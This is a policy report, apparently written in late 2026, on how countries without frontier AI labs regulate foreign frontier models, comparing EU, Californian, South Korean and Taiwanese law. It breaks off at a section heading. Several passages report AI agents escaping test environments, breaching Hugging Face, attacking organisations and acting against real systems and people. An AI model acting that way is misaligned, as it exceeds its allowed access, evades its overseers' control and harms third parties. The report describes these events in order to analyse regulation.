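# AI Laws in States without Frontier Labs: How They Are Designed and What Effect They Have

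## What a state without a frontier lab can regulate

AI laws in states without frontier labs are the statutes, decrees and official standards that governments use to try to regulate AI models built by companies in other countries. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A state without a frontier lab is one where no frontier developer is based, whatever the state's population or wealth. South Korea, Brazil, Australia and Kazakhstan all qualify. Several of these states have passed general AI laws since 2024, using categories and numbers from the European Union or the United States. It is far from obvious what such a law can do to a company in San Francisco.

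### Who builds frontier models, and whom they affect

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the best-resourced frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI labs inside Google and Meta. All five are American, and the other cluster of frontier developers is in China. Dror Poleg, a writer on economics, added up Epoch AI's estimates of the computation behind notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. His total leaves out models without a published estimate, but nobody seriously proposes a third country as a rival.

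Which states count as having no frontier lab depends partly on the definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, chosen using the training-compute threshold that defines a frontier model in Californian law. By its estimates, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both fall below that threshold. The survey also includes the United Kingdom, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London; its parent company, Alphabet, is American. Under a different definition, these three countries would be the first to be reclassified.

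Frontier models affect states that have no frontier developer. Developers determine what a model can do while they train it, and every product that another firm builds on the model inherits those abilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and the safety tuning, which the developer controls, and people can then produce it wherever the model is available. The same is true of help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Open-weight models can reach a country without a seller there, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best of these only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability.

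In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The victim of such a breach need not be a customer of the company or live in a country where it sells anything.

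### Training compute

Lawmakers who want to single out frontier models need a test that does not depend on a company's own opinion of its product. The usual test is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one calculation with two decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. A chip that does a thousand trillion (10^15) of these every second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need just under twelve days, or nearly four months to reach 10^26. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) equates 10^23 FLOP with training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At the same price per operation, 10^25 FLOP would cost tens of millions.

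A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. It is practical because a developer can calculate a model's compute before the model exists, and nobody has to agree on how to measure intelligence. But compute measures the resources used in training, and EU legislators called it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" in a recital to the AI Act. As training methods improve, a given capability takes less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Cheaper hardware also lets developers use more compute, which pushes unremarkable models above it. A legislature that writes the threshold into a statute and doesn't update it will get both errors.

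### Four routes to a foreign developer

A state without a frontier lab can set conditions on access to its market, control the supply of something developers need, build public expertise in testing models, or act jointly with other governments.

Most AI laws work through market access. They have extraterritorial reach, meaning that they apply to companies abroad whose products affect people in the country. The EU's AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. Some laws also require the foreign company to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm inside the country that answers to the regulator. The leverage of these laws depends on how much the company would lose by leaving, so a small market gives a state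 little leverage. It is disputed whether companies extend one market's terms to the rest of the world, the so-called Brussels effect.

The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out before testing it, thinks these states have chosen the wrong approach and should regulate how people use models, not how developers build them. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its own Act, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that Washington treats control of AI development at home as a strategic matter on which it will not take foreign instruction. The survey gives him some support, if only because so few governments have tried anything else. Schwab and colleagues coded 382 provisions and found 22 percent of them in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample puts a binding duty on a model developer to have its models evaluated.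 Because the survey covers only what legislatures have been willing to enact, it does not settle what would happen if one of them went further.

Controls on supply, by contrast, can affect a developer before training starts. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they could withhold something others need. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest of them. Very few states have such suppliers, and one that restricted their sales would hurt its own exporters first.

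Testing expertise usually sits in an AI safety institute, a public body that examines advanced models and advises government. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, reported in July 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests, with nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Regulators and developers both have reason to want such findings, but almost every evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample lacks the legal power to act on what it finds, so its influence depends on developers choosing to listen.

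Joint diplomacy has produced one binding treaty so far, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI of 2024. Schwab and colleagues left it out of their survey because it contains nothing specific to general-purpose models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU is now pressing for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has cited the Hugging Face breach as the sort of incident that crosses borders and will recur. Researchers at the think tank Chatham House, however, expect real coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, because private firms hold the data on what models can do and no international institution has enforcement power.

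### The template from Brussels

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the text that other legislatures most often work from. It takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. Providers of AI for high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Lighter transparency rules require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and deepfakes to be labeled. Most AI falls outside these categories and carries almost no specific duties.

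These tiers regulate uses of AI, while a separate chapter of the Act regulates general-purpose models themselves. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks they pose across the Union, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

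According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission but may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. It can amend the threshold without new legislation, which is sensible because the number may become outdated. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, including how to address risks such as loss of control, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

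The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the general-purpose chapter up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Maximum fines elsewhere in the Act range from 7.5 million euros or 1 percent of turnover for misleading the authorities to 35 million euros or 7 percent for a banned practice, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU.

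In July 2026 an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the timetable for the high-risk rules, which had been due in August 2026 and August 2027. Its recitals give the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
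| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generators already on the market |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
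| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Countries that copied the high-risk tier of the EU AI Act copied rules that do not yet apply in Europe. Fewer countries copied the chapter on general-purpose models, which has started to apply. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in the survey that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea use a capability trigger, and the others rely on a verbal description.

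The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, wider powers over certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. The Office's officials may enter business premises, copy records and question staff, and the Office may impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The right of entry covers only premises in the Union, so officials cannot enter a developer's research offices in California. A smaller state that adopts the same clause will usually have even less to inspect.

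### The templates from the United States

The higher threshold, 10^26, comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies that trained a model with more computation than that to report the training and their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and South Korea still use the threshold.

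California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the main duties. Developers must publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Only companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must publish the frameworks, which explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The statute limits that term to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, for instance because a model escapes its developer's control or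 gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines can reach one million dollars per violation.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it, but the law sets no safety standard and does not require outside testing of the model. That makes it easy to copy, although a legislature elsewhere would lose much of the law's force, which comes from several of the companies having their offices in California, where the attorney general can sue them.

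### Four questions for any such law

Counting statutes says little about their effect. Four questions get closer, and they are the same for every state:

1. Is the measure in force?
2. Does it put a duty on frontier developers, or only on the people and firms that use their models?
3. Has anyone enforced that duty?
4. Has a developer changed its practice, and if so, only in that country or worldwide?

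The second half of the last question matters because a company can sell one identical model everywhere and vary only the paperwork.

For the EU, the answer to the first two questions is mostly yes, though the high-risk chapter has yet to take effect. Enforcement has begun at the mildest level, with formal requests for information. The AI Office sent the first of these on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches, and by early December it was preparing formal investigations, Stanciuc writes, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Act may not cover these breaches, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents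 escaped during tests. The sources think the breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have doubted it. The Commission is still seeking an answer to the fourth question. Uuk reports that its questions to the two companies include how they have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents.

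## South Korea: a general law with a clause for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) calls it the first general AI law anywhere to apply in full, because the high-risk rules in the EU's older Act have not yet taken effect. A basic act, or framework law, sets principles, assigns tasks to ministries and leaves most of the detail to later rules. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the law's full title as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

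The statute has more articles on developing AI than on building trust in it. In the official table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the chapter on promoting AI technology and industry runs from Article 13 to Article 26. The duties on companies take up six articles, 31 to 36, and only Article 32 is specifically about the largest models.

### From bill to decree

The government put a basic AI law on its agenda in December 2019 and left the drafting to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Members of the National Assembly introduced eleven bills in the session that ended in 2024, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023 that included the principle "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed the principle, and the bill lapsed when the session ended. The next Assembly received nineteen new bills,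 which its science committee merged on 26 November 2024 without that principle. In the judiciary committee three weeks later, the chairman argued for passing the bill first and amending any unfinished parts later. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024.

The detailed rules came late. The Ministry of Science and ICT published a draft Enforcement Decree, the presidential order that fills in the Act, in September 2025 and, by its own account, took formal comments from 12 November to 22 December. The government promulgated the final decree on 21 January 2026. Companies had to follow it from the next day, when the ministry also released its guidelines. Five days later, Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's client note, still described the details for the largest models as forthcoming.

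The law borrows mostly from the EU AI Act. Its list of sensitive uses and the duties attached to them resemble the EU's high-risk tier. The drafters left out the EU's bans on particular practices and combined its separate roles of provider (the firm that makes an AI system) and deployer (the firm that uses it) into a single category, the "AI business operator". While merging the bills, they also renamed "high-risk" AI "high-impact" AI, a term from a Canadian bill that never became law.

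Park traces Article 32, which is in force, partly to California's SB 1047, a safety bill that preceded SB 53 and that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Asia Business Daily reported that the number in the decree came from a US national security memorandum.

South Korea followed the EU model even though it has no single market to harmonise. Park's explanation is that the ministry grew out of a telecommunications regulator, was competing with other ministries for control of AI and wanted a law quickly, while civic groups and progressive lawmakers insisted on strong legal safeguards. Park advised the ministry against the EU model in 2021, sits on the presidential AI council and has drafted proposals for changing the Act. He is therefore describing the ministry's motives as an opponent, but the text of the Act supports what he writes about its borrowing from the EU.

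### Labels for generated content

Article 31 requires a company to tell users in advance that its product runs on generative or high-impact AI. The company must also mark the output of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video, as AI-generated. If people could take generated sound, images or video for real, users must be able to recognise clearly that an AI system made it. Artistic works may carry the mark in a way that does not spoil them.

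Under the ministry's guideline, a text label or a logo is enough for content shown inside a chatbot's own window. Content that users can download or share needs either a mark that people can perceive or a machine-readable mark accompanied by at least one visible or audible notice. Deepfakes need a mark that people can perceive. The guideline lists the Gemini logo on Google's images and the Sora logo on OpenAI's videos as acceptable examples, so those companies can comply with branding they already use.

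The duty applies only to businesses. The Act does not cover individuals who make and spread deepfakes with somebody else's tool, although Park thinks these individuals are responsible for most deepfakes. Anyone can also crop out a visible logo.

### High-impact AI

High-impact AI means a system that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of ten listed areas. These areas include energy, drinking water, nuclear plants, medical devices, transport, hiring, lending, public services and school assessment. The government can add areas by decree.

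Under Article 33 a company must check before release whether its system falls into this category, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. If the answer is yes, Article 34 requires:

- a risk management plan
- a plan for explaining the system's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as that is technically feasible
- a plan to protect users
- human oversight
- records that document all this

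Under Article 35, companies must also "endeavour" to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, but they face neither an order nor a fine if they skip the assessment. State bodies must give priority to products that have undergone one, so the incentive is public procurement.

The ministry's guideline then narrowed the high-impact category by limiting many of the listed areas to fully automated systems, which largely excludes hiring software that leaves the decision to a person. Officials said that no service in the country yet counted as high-impact, and that self-driving cars at level 4 or above might later, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. But the decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with transport law, so the ministry's main example of high-impact AI may have few duties under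 the Act.

More strangely, the Act does more to protect companies that use AI than the people they use it on. Suppose a developer builds hiring software, a start-up resells it, and a company uses it to assess a job applicant. In the EU, the developer and the hiring company both have duties meant to protect the applicant. The Korean Act protects the "user", which the ministry takes to include the hiring company. The developer and the start-up must therefore protect the company that bought the software, and the applicant gets very little protection. She does have a general right under Article 3 to ask for an explanation of the result, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* points out.

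The guidelines leave open whether a general-purpose model counts as high-impact when someone else builds a hiring tool on it, a question that matters particularly to frontier developers. The guidelines also expect developers to pass information and training to downstream firms, which an open-weight developer can hardly do when it doesn't know who has downloaded its model.

### Article 32 and its three conditions

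The duties in Article 32 apply to what Korean officials call high-performance AI. The statute itself has a single test: the cumulative computation used in training must reach a level that the decree sets. Article 24 of the decree sets the level and adds two further conditions, and a system must meet all three:

1. Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
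3. Its level of risk is such that it could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The first figure is a total number of operations. Some commentaries wrongly give it as operations per second, a rate that would take a hundred billion chips to reach if each performed a thousand trillion operations per second. The second and third conditions require judgement and can only narrow the group that meets the first. However, the decree covers AI systems in general, while SB 53 covers only foundation models, so a very large system built for one narrow purpose could in principle qualify under the decree.

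An operator that meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life cycle. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The September 2025 draft rules included reporting deadlines of seven days, one month and three months, as well as yearly reports, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The final guideline of January 2026 explains how to determine whether a system is covered, who is responsible for it and how to keep monitoring it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*. Park finds the guideline rigorous but broad and ambiguous. Article 32 doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model.

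Epoch AI's estimates, which Park cites, suggest that at least two models exceeded the compute threshold and were on the market before the ministry published its draft decree. They put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. Park calls such projections speculative and is sure only that no Korean model comes close. The Asia Business Daily reported, while the decree was still a draft, that no model anywhere yet met the threshold but that some would soon. Outsiders can rarely do better than estimate the compute of a closed model, so in practice the ministry depends on developers to report that they have crossed the threshold.

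### Companies abroad

The Act applies to conduct outside South Korea that affects the Korean market or users there, with an exception for national defence and security. A foreign company with no address in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of three size thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won (about 681 million dollars) |
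| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won (about 6.8 million dollars) |
| Average daily users in South Korea, last three months of the previous year | 1 million |

Park lists a fourth trigger, an earlier fine under the Act. The representative answers the government's inquiries and handles safety reports, and may be a Korean law firm. A developer with a place of business in South Korea doesn't need one. The thresholds for needing a representative cover far more foreign companies than Article 32 does. At its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in 1 trillion won in under four days.

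The ministry can investigate possible breaches of the labelling rules, the high-impact duties and Article 32 when it learns of them or receives a complaint. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct the conduct. Its most serious power is to order the suspension of a service, because the company would lose its Korean customers while the order lasted.

Only a few breaches carry fines, of up to 30 million won. A company can be fined directly for failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, or for failing to appoint a representative. Breaking the high-impact rules leads to a fine only if the company then defies a formal order, according to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026). DLA Piper's list of finable breaches implies the same for Article 32. A developer that did no risk assessment for a covered model would be fined only if the ministry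 investigated and issued an order, and the developer ignored it. That fine would also be at most 30 million won.

The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year before it imposes fines, so the first could come on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Officials have said they may extend the grace period. Until it ends, the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

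### The size of the fine

The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars. Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 17 billion dollars. That is roughly 2,100 dollars a second, so the company took in the equivalent of the maximum fine in a little over nine seconds.

The same arithmetic works for California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act:

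| Law | Maximum fine for the duties on large models | Time for Anthropic to take in that sum |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | 30 million won, after a defied order | about 9 seconds |
| California's SB 53 | 1 million dollars per violation | about 8 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover | about 11 days |

The European fine grows with the company because it is a share of turnover, whereas the Korean fine is the same for Anthropic as for a start-up with five employees and would hurt only the start-up. With a fine this low, a large developer needs other reasons to comply, such as the threat of suspension, bad publicity or the wish to sell to Korean ministries.

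### Models below the threshold

The second test concerns who is subject to Article 32. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

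Those models do not meet the decree's first condition, so the other two are irrelevant, even if a model is among the most capable in the world or its developer regards it as dangerous. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be at nine times the EU's threshold but still below Korea's.

Kaplan's statement is limited evidence, because "most" leaves room for some Claude models above the threshold and he was writing about only one company. His remark about inflated estimates could apply to other developers too, but Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 would have to be five times too high for that model to fall below the threshold. Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how its compute is counted. The Korean draft rules came with their own methods for measuring compute, and a regulator that counted every stage of training might get a larger total than the developer. Even so, a threshold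 meant for the most powerful models now misses some of them, and California's SB 53 has the same gap because it uses the same number.

Four months before the Act took effect, ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argued in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that compute is a poor proxy for risk and should be removed from Article 32. Park makes the related point that newer models owe much of their ability to the computation they do while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. ITIF was arguing for lighter regulation, but its criticism equally supports stricter regulation. If compute picks out the wrong models, a legislature worried about frontier AI needs a test of capability, or at least a way to cover individual models that fall below the threshold.

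The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Article 32 of the Korean law has no equivalent, because the statute makes compute the test. But the threshold itself is set only in the decree, so the government can change it without the Assembly. It amended the decree on 20 July 2026 for other reasons. *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a briefing by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, summarises the draft amendment as covering procurement, subsidies, start-up funding and research institutes, and mentions no change to the threshold.

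### Start-ups, civil society and the ministry

In December 2025 the Startup Alliance, a Korean body that supports start-ups, reported that young AI companies found the rules unduly burdensome and that many neither knew about them nor were prepared for them. CCIA (2025), a US trade association of technology firms, wanted narrower definitions and clearer procedures in the decree and asked the ministry to delay enforcement. In the Assembly, Hwang Jeonga, a former scientist on the science committee, introduced a bill in April 2025 to postpone the regulatory provisions for three years, but it did not pass.

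The ministry kept the starting date but responded with the grace period, during which it offered companies support. It described its approach as the minimum necessary regulation. It also interpreted the Act as placing no duties on firms that merely use AI in their own business. This was a concession to industry at large, but it left some start-ups worse off, because the ministry gave developers and resellers, many of which are start-ups, the duties that a company using AI to hire staff would bear in Europe. Park considers this the wrong way round, since the hiring company decides how to use the software and the reseller often has little say.

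Civic groups think the law does too little. The lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy campaigned together throughout for European-style bans and protection for people evaluated by AI systems. When the draft decree came out, civil society called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would hurt their competitiveness (Lee, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*). The Human Rights Commission opposed any postponement and asked for a stronger decree.

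The ministry responded to the criticism that the high-impact rules cover almost nothing by saying that they are there for future risks. Its guideline asks companies to consider the people affected when the user is a business and someone else bears the consequences. The Act gives no basis for that request, so a company could probably ignore it. The presidential AI council has since accepted the substance of the civic groups' complaint. In its action plan, finalized in February 2026, the council tells the ministry to change the protected party in the Act from the "user" to the "affected person" and to separate the duties of developers, distributors and deployers. It also calls for lighter duties on general-purpose models and on firms that resell AI.

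I think civil society has the stronger argument, based on the ministry's own statements. A category with no members doesn't protect anyone yet, though it may later. The start-ups' worry about cost is fair for labelling and paperwork, but it is hard to see how rules without fines, most of which apply to no existing service, have held anyone back so far.

### The Act by December 2026

The Assembly has amended the Act once since it became law in its present form, at the end of December 2025. Some of the changes took effect with the Act and the rest on 21 July 2026. They enlarged the presidential council, encouraged public bodies to buy AI products and strengthened the position of vulnerable groups in impact assessments. In August the government announced national AI ethics principles, with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts quickly pointed out that the principles have no legal force,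 as Lee (2026) reported for The Korea Times in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*.

The changes that the action plan ordered have not yet been made, but on 6 November 2026 the council adopted a framework for all AI legislation. Under it, ministries should amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and rules for companies should clarify current standards instead of adding duties. The council will seek quick legislation if misuse of AI begins to threaten lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, a report for ZDNet Korea. The framework was partly a response to the number of AI bills. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years. The council also set up a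 task force on superintelligence, which is to propose ten additions to the national action plan by June 2027.

South Korea's bargaining position helps to explain this caution. The country has strong platforms of its own, and its leading search engine, Naver, has about 63 percent of the search market, compared with Google's 30 percent. But it has no frontier model, and its companies want the foreign ones. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reported that in August 2026 Ha Jung-woo, the council's standing vice chairman, warned that US export controls on the best models could return at any time, referring to Washington's restriction of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. A government that fears losing access to a model is in a weak position to threaten its developer with suspension. South Korea also has leverage through its memory chips, but the Act does not use it.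 US trade policy gives the government another reason to be lenient with American firms.

South Korea's law is in force, along with its decree and guidelines. On paper, Article 32 places a duty on frontier developers, which few laws outside the EU and the United States do, but it applies only to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. DLA Piper's guide, which is current to the decree amendment of July 2026, describes the ministry's enforcement powers but mentions no model that the ministry has found to be covered by Article 32, no corrective order and no appointed representative. Fines cannot begin before late January 2027.

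Neither Park nor the law firms name a developer that has changed its testing or safeguards because of the Act. The law's clearest requirements for the large American companies today are a notice, a label and, for those without an office in South Korea, a representative there. The companies can meet all three without changing their models.

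## Taiwan: a short law of principles

Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act took effect on 14 January 2026, eight days before South Korea's. It is a much smaller law. The official text, *人工智慧基本法* (2026), from Taiwan's Presidential Office, is four pages long and contains no fines, no compute threshold and no mention of foreign companies. Almost all the duties fall on the government, and twelve of the twenty articles begin with the word "government".

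### From draft to Act

Members of the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, had been proposing AI laws since May 2019. The National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet body for science policy, published a draft of the government's own bill for comment on 15 July 2024 and sent it to the cabinet that October. In February 2025 the cabinet moved the bill to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. It did so because the bill raised questions of national security and high-risk AI, and the ministry already handled AI risk and data governance, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (章, 2026), a law journal article by a former official of Taiwan's intellectual property office.

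The ministry kept the council's seven principles and made the rest more specific. The cabinet's bill of 28 August 2025 required the government to restrict or ban AI uses that break the law, and to settle who is liable when high-risk AI causes harm and how victims are compensated. Research was exempt from the liability rules until someone put the results to use. K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025), a law firm's alert, describes the bill as only slightly revised. Lee and Li's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act Comparison*, from a Taiwanese law firm, gives the liability article more weight because it matters to the people whom AI decisions affect. Neither the council's version nor the cabinet's bill put a duty on companies.

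The bill then went to parliament, which the governing Democratic Progressive Party does not control. Legislators from several parties had proposed more than ten versions of their own, according to PPC Land's *Taiwan drafts AI Basic Act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps*. The Act that passed on 23 December 2025 differs from the cabinet's bill mainly in who is in charge. The middle column of the table below is based on two summaries of the bill, Lee and Li's *Draft of AI Basic Act Released* and Tseng and Cheng's *Executive Yuan Releases its Version of Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*.

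| | Cabinet bill, August 2025 | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 17 | 20 |
| Lead authority | None | National Science and Technology Council |
| National AI committee | None | Chaired by the premier, meets at least once a year |
| Whom ministries consult on gaps in existing law | Ministry of Digital Affairs | National Science and Technology Council |
| Warnings on high-risk products | None | Required once an authority has found the product high-risk |
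| Standards for verifying and tracing AI decisions | Government may set them | No direct counterpart |
| Deadline for revising other laws | None | Two years |

The ruling party opposed naming a lead authority because basic laws traditionally do not have one, but the opposition Kuomintang and Taiwan People's Party outvoted it, as Focus Taiwan reported in *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). The cabinet had also argued, unsuccessfully, that existing cross-ministry meetings could deal with an AI emergency. The council therefore regained the lead ten months after the cabinet had taken the bill away from it, while the digital ministry kept responsibility for the law's most important document, the risk framework it was already drafting.

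### What the government must do

Article 4 sets out seven principles that the government must follow when it promotes AI: sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability. A few have some practical content, such as the transparency principle, which calls for suitable disclosure or labelling of AI output.

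Article 5 instructs the government to avoid harms from AI, including injury to life, freedom or property, damage to social order, national security or the environment, and unlawful discrimination, false advertising or misinformation. Focus Taiwan instead summarised it as a rule that AI applications must not do these things. Under Article 16, the authority for the sector concerned must restrict or prohibit such uses "in accordance with law", so it needs a power from another statute. The Act itself does not ban any specific practice, unlike the EU's AI Act, which bans social scoring.

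These sector authorities, the ministries and regulators responsible for fields such as finance, health and transport, do most of the work. They write the rules that companies will eventually have to follow. The National Science and Technology Council oversees the Act and staffs the premier's committee, which writes a national AI development plan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs writes the risk framework, provides or recommends testing tools, and advises on which products count as high-risk.

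Much of the rest of the law is about growth. The government must set aside money for AI as far as its finances allow, offer subsidies and tax breaks, open up public data and publish a yearly report on the results. It must also help people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. The draft budget for 2026 included over 30 billion Taiwan dollars (about 950 million US dollars) for AI projects, according to *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* (Mok and Chu, 2026).

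The Act contains one deadline. By 14 January 2028 the government must review its laws and administrative measures and change those that conflict with the Act or leave a gap. Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, lists three earlier deadlines that are not in the text: impact assessments within three months, a risk assessment of the government's existing AI uses within six, and internal rules for those uses within twelve. The three-month deadline comes from a resolution that the legislature attached to its vote. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, it runs from the passage of the Act, so the assessments were due on 23 March 2026. The ministry published them a day early. They covered children, human rights and gender, and the experts the ministry consulted put deepfakes among the top three risks in all of them, according to CNA's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高*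 (2026).

### What companies must do

One sentence in Article 5 of the Act comes close to putting a duty on companies. It requires an AI product or system to clearly carry precautions or a warning, but only after the sector authority has consulted the digital ministry and found it to be a high-risk application. The sentence does not specify who must attach the warning, and there is no penalty if nobody does. Because it opens with the best interests of children, a company could argue that it covers only products that affect minors, but the digital ministry applies it to all high-risk AI.

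Everything else is addressed to the state. 章 concludes that the Act does not reach private firms or individuals, and JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI laws, also reports that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector. Anyone injured by an AI system has to rely on older law, such as the Civil Code or the Consumer Protection Act, under which the maker of a self-driving car might be liable.

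Article 17 exempts research before practical use from the coming liability rules for high-risk AI, but it does not exempt tests in a real environment or products and services based on the research. An agent that escapes from a closed test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, is hard to classify because the developer did not choose to test in a real environment, but the agent ended up in one. The EU's research exclusion has caused a similar dispute. Taiwan's liability rules could still settle the point because nobody has written them yet.

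### The risk classification framework

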